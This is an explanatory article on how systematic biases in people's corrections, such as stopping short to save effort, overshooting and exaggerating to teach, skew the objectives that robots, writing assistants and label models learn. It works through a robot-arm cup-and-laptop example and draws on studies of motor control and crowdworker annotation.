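# Systematic biases in human corrections and their effect on learned objectives

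## How a learner infers an objective from a correction

In learning from corrections, a machine infers what a person wants from the changes that person makes to its behaviour. This is a form of reward learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system works out a goal from human behaviour because nobody has managed to write the goal down. Corrections are attractive as data because people already make them to get their own work done. But someone may stop short of what they want, go past it, or let an error stand, and may do so in the same way each time. A system that assumes such corrections are accurate will learn a goal that differs from what the person wants.

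A correction is any change a person makes to what a machine is doing or has produced. Robotics researchers have mostly studied pushes. For example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk, and someone sitting there pushes the arm away from their laptop. An ordinary controller gives way to the push and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that the push carries information about the rest of the task, and later work on physical corrections builds on its mathematical account.

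*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how people correct a writing assistant's text. A language model drafts an email from a short description, and the user rewrites whatever is unsuitable before using it. What counts as unsuitable may depend on the occasion. In the email task of *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), for example, a user may want one style for a friend and another for a colleague.

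Finally, annotators correct labels. In pre-annotation, a system suggests a label for each item and a person reviews it. For example, in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports.

In each case, a person (the corrector) makes a change, and a system (the learner) tries to infer an objective from it. An objective is a general rule that scores behaviour, usually by adding up features with a weight on each. A feature is any measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the length of an email or the distance between a cup and a laptop. When the corrections are to labels, the learner is usually a model that will train on the corrected data, and it has to recover the rule that decides which label is right.

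### The cup and the laptop

Suppose the robot's planned path brings the cup within 10 cm of the laptop, and the person wants it to stay 30 cm away. Distance from the laptop is one feature the robot uses to score paths. If it were the only one, the robot would carry the cup as far away as its arm could reach, so the robot also penalizes path length. In simulations by Losey and colleagues, the robot starts with weight on path length alone, so it moves in a straight line.

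A small formula makes the trade-off concrete. Let d be the distance in centimetres at which the cup passes the laptop, let w be the weight on that distance, and let a detour cost more the longer it gets:

score = w × d − (d − 10)² / 40

The best-scoring path then passes 10 + 20w centimetres from the laptop. With w at 0 the robot keeps to its original 10 cm, and with w at 1 it passes at 30 cm. The constants were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Losey and colleagues score whole trajectories, with features that run from 0 to 1, but the problem is the same. The person's weight is 1, the robot's is 0, and the learner's only evidence is a push.

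Losey and colleagues add to the person's objective a penalty that grows with the square of the force the person applies. The person wants the cup to pass at the right distance and also wants to avoid pushing.

### What the learner assumes about the person

To learn about w from a push, the learner needs a corrector model, which is an assumption about how people push. If people pushed at random, each push would be equally likely under every objective, and the learner would have no reason to change its weights. Losey and colleagues assume that people tend to choose pushes that lead to a high score, which includes what the robot does afterwards, and that a push becomes exponentially less likely as its score falls.

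This assumption is called Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give its general form, in which the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). They show that this formula can cover comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and traces its form to Luce's 1959 condition that the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available.

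The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter. Its effect is easiest to see with two options, where the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B))). By the formula for the cup, a person whose weight is 1 scores a path at 30 cm at 20 points, a path at 26 cm at 19.6 and the original path at 10 cm at 10. The model then predicts these choices:

| β | Picks 30 cm over 26 cm | Picks 30 cm over 10 cm |
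|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 73% |
| 1 | 60% | more than 99% |
| 5 | 88% | more than 99% |

When β is zero, the person chooses between the two paths at random. As β rises, they pick the better path more reliably, though they still make far more mistakes when the paths are close in value than when they are far apart.

β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Multiply every score by ten and divide β by ten, and every probability in the table stays where it was, so that choices alone, as Pitis points out, can identify only the product of the two. The formula of Losey and colleagues has no separate β at all, and the size of the weights does its work. Where β does appear, designers usually fix it in advance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes that as the standard approach to learning from human feedback, and *Q-based Variational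 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for inferring rewards require it.

If the person can stop the cup at any distance, the same formula produces a bell curve for the cup's objective, centred on 30 cm, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 cm when β is 1 and 2 cm when β is 5. Changing β changes the width of the curve but not its centre. The learner can therefore use β to account for a careless person who sometimes stops at 26 cm and sometimes at 34 cm, but not for one who regularly stops at 26 cm while wanting 30 cm. The effort penalty could in principle account for the second person, since it pulls the curve back towards the starting point.

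### From the push to a new weight

Exact computation with this model is far too slow for a robot that has to react while somebody is holding its arm, so Losey and colleagues simplify it. Their robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of tracking a probability for every possible set. It also compares whole trajectories, so it does not have to value each force separately.

To compare trajectories, the robot needs one that represents the push. The person pushes at one moment and one point on the path, and the robot spreads the effect along the rest, shifting neighbouring points smoothly while keeping the start and end fixed. The result is the deformed trajectory. Losey and colleagues assume that this is the trajectory the person intended, or close to it, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020)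 makes the same assumption. This is a large assumption, because the designers choose the constant that determines how many centimetres of deformation a given force produces. The "intended" path is therefore partly an interpretation before any learning begins.

The learner then looks for weights under which the deformed trajectory scores well above the original one, with a restraint on how far the weights may move from where they started. After some approximation, in which the effort penalty drops out because it does not depend on the weights, a short rule remains:

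new weight = old weight + α × (feature value on the corrected path − feature value on the original path)

The learner applies this rule to every feature whose weight it does not know. If the corrected path passes further from the laptop, the weight on distance goes up, while the weight of any feature the correction leaves unchanged stays the same. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and the robot then plans a new path with the new weights. The rule adds up the effects of multiple corrections as though they were independent. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption, because a person who moves one of two robot arms out of danger may have to squash the bag both arms are carrying, then fix the bag with another push.

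The simplifications seem to reduce performance only slightly. Losey and colleagues simulated a person whose behaviour matched the model's assumptions exactly, and measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Normalised regret was 0.62 for the quick rule and 0.55 for a fuller calculation. In a simulated laptop task, a robot that learned from the deformed trajectories avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections.

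The researchers also had ten people correct a real robot arm in three tasks, one of which involved a laptop. The learning robot required less force and less time from participants than a conventional controller. The researchers had chosen the objective and shown participants the desired path beforehand, so the experiment tested whether the robot can learn a goal that is already clear to the person correcting it.

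### Gain, and the literal learner

Suppose the person pushes the cup out to 26 cm and lets go. They needed to move it 20 cm but moved it only 16 cm. The gain of a correction is the change a person made divided by the change needed to reach what they want, here 16 / 20 = 0.8. A gain below 1 is an undercorrection and a gain above 1 is an overshoot. Gain applies to anything measured on a scale. For example, a person who wants a 200-word draft cut to 100 words but stops at 120 has also corrected with a gain of 0.8. Gain does not apply to a choice between categories, where a person can fail to change a wrong label (a missed correction) or change a right one (a needless correction).

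A literal learner assumes that the corrected result is exactly what the person wants. If the correction leaves the cup at 26 cm, the learner infers a weight of 0.8 in the objective, since 10 + 20 × 0.8 = 26. It then uses that weight to plan later paths, including paths past other laptops.

The update rule of Losey and colleagues can produce the same result. With a learning rate α of 0.05, a change of 16 cm adds 0.8 to the weight, and the robot's next path passes at 26 cm. With half that learning rate, the next path passes at 18 cm. The rule contains no target distance, and the resulting path depends on the learning rate as well as the push.

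How much a learner infers also depends on which alternatives it assumes the person had. Jeon and colleagues treat a correction as a choice among all the displacements the person could have made. If β is very high, the chosen displacement must be at least as good as every other. For a cup at 26 cm, only a weight of 0.8 satisfies this, so the learner rules out the true weight of 1. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assume only that the person prefers the corrected path to the original. At high β, this implies only that 26 cm is better than 10 cm, which holds for any weight above 0.4, that is, any preferred distance beyond 18 cm. This range is less precise but includes the true weight. Text edits present a similar choice, since a learner can treat the edited email as a target to imitate, as a preference over the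 draft, or as a measure of the effort the draft required from the user.

### Random error and bias

An error of 4 cm in one push may not matter much, but the same error repeated over the next hundred pushes does. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, distinguishes random from systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and its average is generally assumed to be zero. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. Bias here means systematic error, so a gain that falls steadily over an afternoon is also a bias.

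Imagine two people who both want the cup at 30 cm and whose corrections scatter with a standard deviation of 4 cm. One centres on 30 cm. The other has an average gain of 0.8 and centres on 26 cm. A literal learner collects corrections from each, all starting from the original path at 10 cm, and takes the average. Its typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is then:

| Number of corrections | Random error only | Random error and a gain of 0.8 |
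|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 cm | 5.7 cm |
| 25 | 0.8 cm | 4.1 cm |
| 100 | 0.4 cm | 4.0 cm |

With a biased corrector, corrections after the twenty-fifth have almost no benefit and only make the learner more certain of 26 cm. If the robot replans between corrections, the person can push again. A second push from 26 cm with the same gain would bring the cup to 29.2 cm, provided the person still thinks it is worth the effort.

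Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a result of the same form for the next stage, when a system trains its behaviour on rewards that contain errors. In REINFORCE, a classic trial-and-error training method, random errors that average zero add scatter to the direction of learning but leave it correct on average, and more trial runs reduce the scatter. A systematic error generally shifts the direction, and more runs do not remove the shift.

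Recruiting more people helps only if their biases differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters whose judgements train chatbots may err in the same direction if they work under the same conditions, and that the reward model is then likely to learn the shared shift as if it were a preference. The paper bases this argument on how such models train and does not measure the size of the effect, but the cup example supports it, since a hundred people with a gain of 0.8 produce the same 26 cm as one person correcting a hundred times.

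JCGM notes, however, that one can compensate for a known bias. A learner that knew the gain was 0.8 would divide the observed 16 cm by 0.8, get 20 cm, and send the cup past the laptop at 30 cm.

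## Effort and undercorrection

Pushing a robot takes force, rewriting an email takes time, and checking a suggested label takes attention. Someone who weighs this effort against the remaining error will usually stop before the error is fully corrected. For example, a person who wants the cup at 30 cm may have good reason to let go of the arm even though they can see the cup passing at 26 cm. Effort can therefore produce a gain below 1 even in a person who is skilled and knows what they want. It can also explain why some errors get no correction.

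### How effort shortens a correction

Suppose the person dislikes error in proportion to its square, and dislikes effort in proportion to the square of the change they make:

cost = (wanted distance − resulting distance)² + λ × (change)²

The number λ (lambda) sets how much effort matters relative to error. The squared error follows from the score already used for the cup. For a person whose weight is 1, a path at d centimetres scores (d − 30)² / 40 points below the best one, so the error term is the lost score times 40. The effort term resembles the penalty that Losey and colleagues put on force, but it penalises centimetres of change instead.

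Let g be the gap between the original distance and the wanted one. A change of c centimetres leaves an error of g − c, so the cost is (g − c)² + λc². The first few centimetres are cheap and remove a lot of error. Each further centimetre removes less and costs more, until the two balance at g − c = λc. Rearranged, this gives:

change = g / (1 + λ)

The gain is therefore 1 / (1 + λ). If λ is 0.25, the gain is 0.8. A person who needs to move the cup 20 cm then moves it 16 cm and leaves it at 26 cm. Moving it the last 4 cm would reduce the error cost by 16 but raise the effort cost by 36.

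If the robot keeps to the corrected path and the person pushes again, each push leaves a fifth of the previous gap, and the third push brings the cup to 29.8 cm. If the robot returns to its old path after every run, the person faces the same 20 cm gap and makes the same 16 cm push each time.

The direction of the bias depends on the robot's original path. If that path had passed at 50 cm, the same person would have pulled the cup in to 34 cm. A literal learner would infer a weight of 0.8 from the first correction and 1.2 from the second, though the person's weight is 1 in both cases.

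The formula also assumes that the person considers only the current run. If they expect the robot to repeat the corrected path ten times, the error counts ten times and the effort once. This is the same as dividing λ by ten, and the best push then ends at 29.5 cm. Someone who expects the robot to work out the rest from a nudge has a reason to push less. The original corrector model of Losey and colleagues is close to this case, since it assumes that the person chooses a push as though the robot will behave optimally from the next moment on.

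### The errors nobody corrects

So far even a tiny gap is worth a tiny push, because a small change costs almost nothing. In practice the person has to look up, put down what they are doing and reach for the arm, and this costs about the same whether the push is 1 cm or 20 cm. Call this fixed cost K. Leaving the error alone costs g². The best available push costs g² × λ / (1 + λ), plus K. The push therefore saves g² / (1 + λ) before the fixed cost, and the person acts only if that saving is greater than K:

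g > √(K × (1 + λ))

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold, which is 5 cm when K is 20 and λ is 0.25. The original gap of 20 cm is far above it, so the person pushes the cup out to 26 cm. This leaves a gap of 4 cm. A second push would reduce the person's other costs by 12.8, which is less than the fixed cost of 20, so the person leaves the cup there. A literal learner then stays at 26 cm for as long as the person's costs stay the same.

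The table shows where the cup ends up for other values of λ when K is 20 and the robot adopts each corrected path before the person decides whether to push again.

| λ | Gain | After the first push | Intervention threshold | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 cm | 4.5 cm | 30 cm |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 26 cm | 5 cm | 26 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 23.3 cm | 5.5 cm | 27.8 cm |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 cm | 6.3 cm | 25 cm |

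A person with a λ of 0.5 ends up closer to what they want than a person with a λ of 0.25, even though effort bothers them more. The first push leaves the person with the higher λ 6.7 cm away, which is far enough to make a second push worthwhile. The other person is only 4 cm away after the first push, so a second isn't worth the effort. The final error therefore does not always rise with λ.

A threshold also changes what a learner can conclude when nobody pushes. With a threshold of 5 cm, a person who leaves the cup alone at 26 cm might want any distance from 21 to 31 cm. A learner that treats the absence of a push as approval will count every run without one as further evidence that the person wants 26 cm.

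Some recent models do include a threshold. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections by 120 people. One method they tested, adapted from an earlier system called MILE, estimates how good the person considers the current state and how good a state the robot could be expected to reach. The probability of an intervention depends on the difference between the two minus a threshold, which is learned from the data. The probability is 50% at the threshold and changes gradually on either side, which is more realistic than a sharp cut-off at 5 cm. Like Larian and colleagues, Wang and Fitzgerald infer from the correction itself only that the new path is better than the one it replaced. Some of their new methods also learn from the moments before the person steps in, assuming either that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily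 worse or that it had peaked and then declined.

A correction that stops when the result is just acceptable to the person could be useful evidence, if the learner knew that the person had stopped there. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that such a correction can reveal how strong a preference is relative to the effort of moving. In their system, the person can move a laptop instead of the robot, and stops when the robot's existing path has become acceptable. They leave recovering feature weights from such stopping points to future work.

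### Where the effort term goes

If effort shortens pushes, a learner whose corrector model includes an effort penalty ought to allow for this. The model of Losey and colleagues penalises intended trajectories far from the robot's original path, but one step of their approximation removes this penalty from the rule their robot uses.

To turn scores into probabilities, the learner must divide by the normaliser, a total over every trajectory the person might have intended. A robot cannot compute this total exactly while somebody is pushing its arm, so Losey and colleagues use Laplace's method, which replaces a difficult integral with one over a bell curve. In the resulting formula, all that remains of the normaliser is the reward of the original path. The formula also includes the penalty on the push the person actually made, but this penalty is the same for every set of weights, so it drops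 out when the learner compares them.

With only one feature, the exact calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take β as 1, write c for the observed change, and drop every term that does not involve the weight w. The logarithm of the probability of the push is then:

w × c − 10w² / (1 + λ)

The second term comes from the normaliser. A person with a high weight on distance would probably have pushed a long way, so a short push is evidence against a high weight. λ appears in the denominator because even someone who cares a lot will push less far when pushing takes more effort, which weakens that evidence. The expression is highest at w = (1 + λ) × c / 20. For a push of 16 cm and a λ of 0.25, this gives a weight of 1, and the robot's next path passes at 30 cm. Exact inference multiplies the observed change by 1 + λ, which undoes the gain of 0.8 if the learner has the right value of λ.

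In the approximate version only w × c remains. That expression grows without limit as w increases, so only the restraint on how far the weight may move keeps the weight finite. The learned weight therefore depends heavily on the learning rate α. With α at 0.0625 instead of the earlier 0.05, a push of 16 cm would raise the weight to 1. A designer who tuned α on people with a gain of 0.8 could arrive at this value and compensate for effort without modelling it. But a single learning rate cannot suit two people with different effort costs, or two features that are not equally hard to correct.

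*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) uses effort to detect missing features instead. Its robot, which also carries a cup near a laptop, searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features. If the person pushed much harder than that, the robot concludes that its features explain the push poorly and learns less from the push. This is a sensible test for a missing feature, but it does not detect undercorrection. A person who moves the cup to 26 cm by the easiest route has wasted no effort, so the robot will place full confidence in the push.

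### Undershoot in aimed movements

The best evidence that people stop short to save effort comes from simple reaching. A fast reach usually has two parts, a main movement that covers most of the distance and a small adjustment at the end. The optimized submovement model predicts that the main movements will centre on the target, with as many landing beyond it as short of it. A later theory predicts that they will centre slightly short of it, because an overshoot takes more time and energy to correct. The arm has to stop and reverse after an overshoot, but only has to continue after an undershoot.

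Gravity can be used to test this because a person who overshoots a downward reach has to lift the arm back up. People should therefore stop shorter when reaching down than when reaching up. Roberts (2020), in *Energy minimization within target-directed aiming*, asked 16 people to touch squares on an upright screen as quickly and accurately as they could. The squares were 16 cm apart and either 0.5 or 2 cm wide. The main movement fell further short when people aimed down than when they aimed up, and further short for small squares than for large ones. Both differences were still present when the finger came to rest after the final adjustment.

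The effect of direction persisted for the large squares, although Roberts had expected it to disappear because people rarely miss them and have less need to guard against an overshoot. People either took no account of the lower risk or were more cautious than the theory requires. The effect of target size is also in dispute. Roberts cites an earlier experiment by Slifkin and Eder in which people aimed at the centre of small targets and fell short on large ones. That experiment used a virtual display and measured the very end of the movement, and some of its targets were about 8 cm wide, so people may have stopped once they were inside the target.

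In aiming, people undershoot because their movements vary and an overshoot is harder to repair, whereas in the λ formula they stop short because moving further takes effort. Suppose a person's pushes scatter around their aim with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and each centimetre beyond a target of 30 cm bothers them twice as much as each centimetre short of it. Their best aim is then 28.3 cm. The shortfall of 1.7 cm would be the same for a target of 10 cm or 40 cm, and it would halve if they became twice as precise. With a λ of 0.25, the shortfall is always a fifth of the distance. Multiplying every change by 1.25 would therefore correct the undershoot caused by effort, but not the one caused by aiming.

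People also do not undershoot with every part of the body. Earlier research had often found that rapid eye movements, or saccades, fall short by 5 to 10%, which some researchers also explained as a way to save energy or time. In *No Evidence for a Saccadic Range Effect*, Nuthmann, Vitu and colleagues (2016) measured saccades to visible targets 0.5 to 17.5 degrees from the point where people were looking. In their two larger experiments, with 10 and 12 participants, they found no systematic undershoot for targets nearer than 12.5 degrees. At 15 degrees the eyes fell short by 3.5% in one experiment and 1.7% in the other, and at 17.5 degrees by 5.5% and 4.0%.

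The largest of these figures corresponds to a λ of about 0.06, and the results for near targets to a λ of about zero, so no single value fits both. Other laboratories have reported undershoot at shorter distances, and in Nuthmann and colleagues' third experiment people fell short of some nearer targets when they had to look at a remembered location. Still, a designer has no good reason to assume one gain for all movements and distances. An eye is also much easier to move than a robot arm, so accurate saccades do not rule out effort as a cause of short pushes.

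There is less direct evidence about pushes. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that greater physical effort was associated with more precise corrections of a robot, which is consistent with a trade-off between saving effort and being precise.

People may also stop short because they misjudge where their hand is. *The role of differential delays in integrating transient visual and proprioceptive information* (Cameron, de la Malla and López-Moliner, 2014) reviews experiments in which people moved a hand they could not see and then reported its position. In one, people overestimated the distance the hand had moved by 0.5 to 0.9 cm. Someone who made that mistake with the cup would let go slightly too early, and no value of λ would describe the reason. But in another experiment with a similar task, people underestimated the distance. The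 effect may also depend on not seeing the hand, so a person watching the cup should be less prone to it.

### Error and effort in motor adaptation

Experiments on motor adaptation follow people over many movements while a machine disturbs the limb, which is closer than a single reach to the situation of someone who repeatedly corrects the same robot. In *Motor adaptation as a greedy optimization of error and effort*, Emken, Benítez Iglesias and colleagues (2007) showed that adaptation can be described as minimising a weighted sum of error and effort, one movement at a time. This is more general than the common description of adaptation as learning to anticipate the disturbance and eliminate the error. Their account predicts a simple equation for how errors change from step to step, with coefficients that must fall within a certain range. The coefficients fell within that range when people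 walked while a robot applied forces to them. The equation also held when the researchers varied the strength of the forces and exposed people to them repeatedly, two conditions in which they thought it might fail.

A companion paper, Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, sets out the mechanism. A robot lifts a walker's leg too high during each step, and the walker learns to resist. The force from the walker's muscles on the next step is:

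next force = f × current force − g × current error

Here g is the strength of the response to error, and f is a forgetting factor slightly below 1. Without any error, the force would shrink a little with every step. The walker therefore never removes the error completely, but settles where it is just large enough to maintain the force. For example, if f is 0.9 and g is 0.4 times the stiffness of the leg, the walker removes 80% of the original error and leaves 20%, the same proportions as when the person moves the cup from 10 to 26 cm. *Context-dependent memory decay is evidence of effort minimization in motor learning* uses a cost of the same form as the one for the cup, with the squared size of the motor command as the effort.

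This model predicts that people will come to rely on a robot that keeps their errors small, because they keep reducing their effort whenever errors are small. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* tested this with stroke survivors and healthy people as a powered exoskeleton supported their steps. Contrary to the prediction, neither group came to rely on the support. The paper suggests that visual feedback on each step may have kept the patients motivated, and that the final block of 50 supported steps may have been too short for the healthy group.

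Saving effort can also mean doing more at the start. *Bridging Dynamical Systems and Optimal Trajectory Approaches to Speech Motor Control* describes simulated jaw movements that begin with a small overcorrection against a disturbing force, and cites work on arm reaching in which such an overcorrection minimised total effort. In the cup example, the person pushes once against a robot that gives way, which leads to undercorrection. Against a robot that resists more strongly later in its path, a larger early push might take less effort overall.

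### When a correction has to be typed

Annotators who review suggested labels need little physical force, but they still have to find the right answer and enter it. Beck and colleagues directly varied this effort in an experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each participant checked ten emissions figures, one per table, each for a particular year and type of emission. The figures were presented as coming from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them, so they knew which were wrong and why.

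The experiment varied three conditions in every combination, which made eight groups. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the right one. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the other seven tables, which were the same for everyone and had four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

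Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections. They missed more of the wrong suggestions, as one would expect if each correction takes more effort. But they made fewer needless corrections, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task, the drop in corrections remained but the difference in accuracy disappeared.

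An intervention threshold for labels predicts this pattern. Suppose a participant thinks a suggestion is wrong with probability p, values a right answer at V, and counts the effort of rejecting as a loss of K. Rejecting has an expected value of pV − K and accepting has (1 − p)V, so they should reject only when p is above ½ + K / (2V). If rejecting takes no effort, the threshold is 50%. If K is a fifth of V, it rises to 60%, and the participant accepts every suggestion they think is between 50% and 60% likely to be wrong. This leads to more missed corrections but fewer needless ones.

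If people judged these probabilities well, a cut-off of 50% would give the highest accuracy, and any extra effort required to correct a suggestion would lower it. Accuracy did not fall, so another factor must have been involved. Participants who only had to click may have rejected suggestions too readily. Alternatively, those who had to enter a figure may have looked for it in the table and found that the suggestion was right, in which case the extra work made them more careful as well as more reluctant to make corrections. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work as weak.

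The accuracy result also depends on how many of the suggestions were wrong. If all seven had been wrong, there would have been no needless corrections to avoid, and the rise in missed corrections would have lowered accuracy. Two sets of labels can also be equally accurate but differ as training data, because every missed correction puts one of the suggesting system's own errors into the training set. Where this matters, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrected values. Accepting and rejecting would then take the first group about the same effort.

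The other two conditions made no clear difference. Participants who started with three wrong suggestions later corrected about as much as those who started with three correct ones. The chance of a bonus did not improve accuracy either, perhaps because the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to earn, or because people were already doing their best.

Participants' ability to tell whether a figure was correct mattered far more than any of the conditions. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. On one table, where the suggestion was correct but only a specialist would have known it, accuracy was 21%. Missed corrections like these look the same in the data as those caused by lack of effort,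 but making corrections easier would do little to prevent them.

Attitudes to AI were also related to performance. About 1,200 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI less favourably made more corrections, including more needless ones, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The link between favourable views and missed errors held in the regression. Beck and colleagues did not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between these people may explain part of the link. The participants who had not taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

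## Overshoot and unintended side effects

A person can also move the cup too far. If they let go at 34 cm instead of 30 cm, the gain is 1.2, and a literal learner infers a weight of 1.2. A push may also change something the person didn't mean to change, such as the cup's angle, and the learner may treat that change as a preference too.

### Overshoot over several rounds

If the robot adopts each corrected path and the person pushes again with the same gain, every round multiplies the remaining error by (1 − gain). With a gain of 1.2, the multiplier is −0.2. The first push turns a 20 cm error into a 4 cm error on the other side of the target. The second brings the cup back slightly too far, to 29.2 cm, leaving an error of 0.8 cm.

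| Gain | After one push | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 cm | 29.2 cm | 29.8 cm |
| 1.2 | 34 cm | 29.2 cm | 30.2 cm |
| 1.8 | 46 cm | 17.2 cm | 40.2 cm |
| 2 | 50 cm | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 2.2 | 54 cm | 1.2 cm | 64.6 cm |

Gains of 0.8 and 1.2 leave errors of the same size, but the person with a gain of 1.2 keeps changing direction. With a gain between 1 and 2, the swings shrink. At exactly 2 they continue forever, and above 2 each correction leaves the cup further from 30 cm. A gain below zero, which means a push in the wrong direction, also makes the error grow. An intervention threshold can end the process early. With a threshold of 5 cm, the person with a gain of 1.2 leaves the cup at 34 cm.

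Someone watching the cup would probably push more gently long before the swings became dangerous. But the robot's learning rate, which the person can't see directly, can cause the same swings. With α at 0.05, the robot's next path passes exactly where the person left the cup. The learning rate multiplies the person's gain, so if the designer raised α to 0.0625 to compensate for a gain of 0.8, corrections by a person with a gain of 1.2 would move the path to 40 cm, then 25 cm, then 32.5 cm. With α above 0.1, even perfectly accurate pushes would produce growing swings.

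### Misjudging weight, force and position

Information from the eyes and muscles reaches the brain late, so a person moving something quickly has to predict how it will respond. *Effects of model inaccuracies on reaching movements with intermittent control* (Gindin, Benyamini and Zacksenhouse, 2019) simulated what happens when the prediction is wrong. The simulated hand had 0.6 seconds to reach a target 20 cm away, with a sensory delay of 0.15 seconds. Its controller assumed a mass of 2 kg and a certain amount of damping (resistance that grows with speed), while the true mass and damping were varied by up to a quarter in either direction.

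The hand overshot when it was heavier or less damped than expected, and undershot when it was lighter or more damped. With less damping, the same effort carries the hand further. A heavier hand probably overshoots because it starts slowly, the controller adds force to catch up, and the planned braking is then too weak. In the simulations, a slow start went with overshoot when the expected mass was wrong and with undershoot when the expected damping was wrong. Both patterns agree with an earlier experiment in which an exoskeleton changed the inertia and damping of healthy people's arms.

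Gindin and colleagues measured the overshoot at the hand's first correction, so a person with time to adjust could still end up on target. They also simulated a hand moving by itself, not one pushing a robot. A robot arm's designers choose much of the resistance a person feels, so someone used to a heavily damped arm might overshoot on a less damped one, at least until they have practised with it.

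People can also infer from the arm's resistance where the robot plans to go. Losey and colleagues could have replanned the path from wherever the person had moved the arm, but then the arm would never have pushed back. They argue that without this feedback, people cannot easily work out what the robot is now planning or whether it needs another correction.

People also misjudge how hard they are pressing. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) asked six pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's finger. They told each person to press back with the same force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told. A motor started the exchange with 0.25 newtons of force. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, and after eight turns it had grown by 3.2 newtons.

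To find out why, the researchers had 12 other people reproduce a force that a motor applied to their left index finger. They consistently used too much force when they pressed on that finger with their right hand, but were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and weakens them, so that a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

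This could matter for a robot that learns from force. In Losey and colleagues' method, the path deforms in proportion to the push, so someone who pressed 50% harder than they meant to would produce an "intended" path at 40 cm instead of 30 cm. But the participants were pressing on their own finger, not on something outside their body like a robot arm. A later paper, *Functional Connectivity between the Cerebellum and Somatosensory Areas Implements the Attenuation of Self-Generated Touch*, found that the force people used depended on whether they pressed directly above the other finger, pressed 25 cm to the side of it, or moved a slider. It is therefore uncertain how large the error would be for pushes on a robot, and a person who watches the cup has less reason to rely on force.

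Overshoot also occurs when people work from a remembered position. In *Wrist Proprioception* (2016), Marini, Squeri and colleagues used a robot to turn the wrists of 24 blindfolded people to a target angle, hold them there for three seconds and move them away. The participants then tried to return to the target. When they started from the same position as the robot had, they overshot by an average of 2.4 degrees. The targets were 16, 24 or 32 degrees away, so this is a gain of about 1.1. When the starting position varied, the average overshoot was 0.4 degrees, which was less than its uncertainty, and most people undershot when bending and straightening the wrist. The gain therefore depends on where the movement starts, even for one joint.

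### Exaggerating to teach

Some people overshoot on purpose. A parent who wants a child to look both ways before crossing may turn their own head much further than they need to. Someone who thinks the robot hasn't noticed the laptop may push the cup well clear of it to draw the robot's attention to it.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of teaching. An ordinary learner infers the objective that best explains the behaviour it sees. The teacher in the model anticipates this inference and chooses the behaviour that would make the learner most confident of the right objective, even if a more direct route to the goal exists.

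The cup example shows when this leads to overshoot. Suppose the person thinks the robot is choosing between an objective that favours 10 cm and one that favours 30 cm. With β at 1 and no initial preference between them, a cup at 30 cm makes the 30 cm objective about 22,000 times as likely as the other. A cup at 34 cm makes it about 1.2 million times as likely, so overshooting separates the two objectives more clearly. But if the robot might also think the person wants 50 cm, a push to 34 cm reduces the odds of 30 cm over 50 cm from about 22,000 to 400. Exaggeration helps only if it moves away from the alternatives the learner is considering, and the person has to guess what those are.

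Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments, each with about 60 people. In the first, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some were paid for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. The teachers more often took the route that ruled out the other goals. In the second experiment, the grid had coloured tiles that could be safe or cost points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those teaching wandered across several safe colours and walked in loops. The teachers revisited places 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

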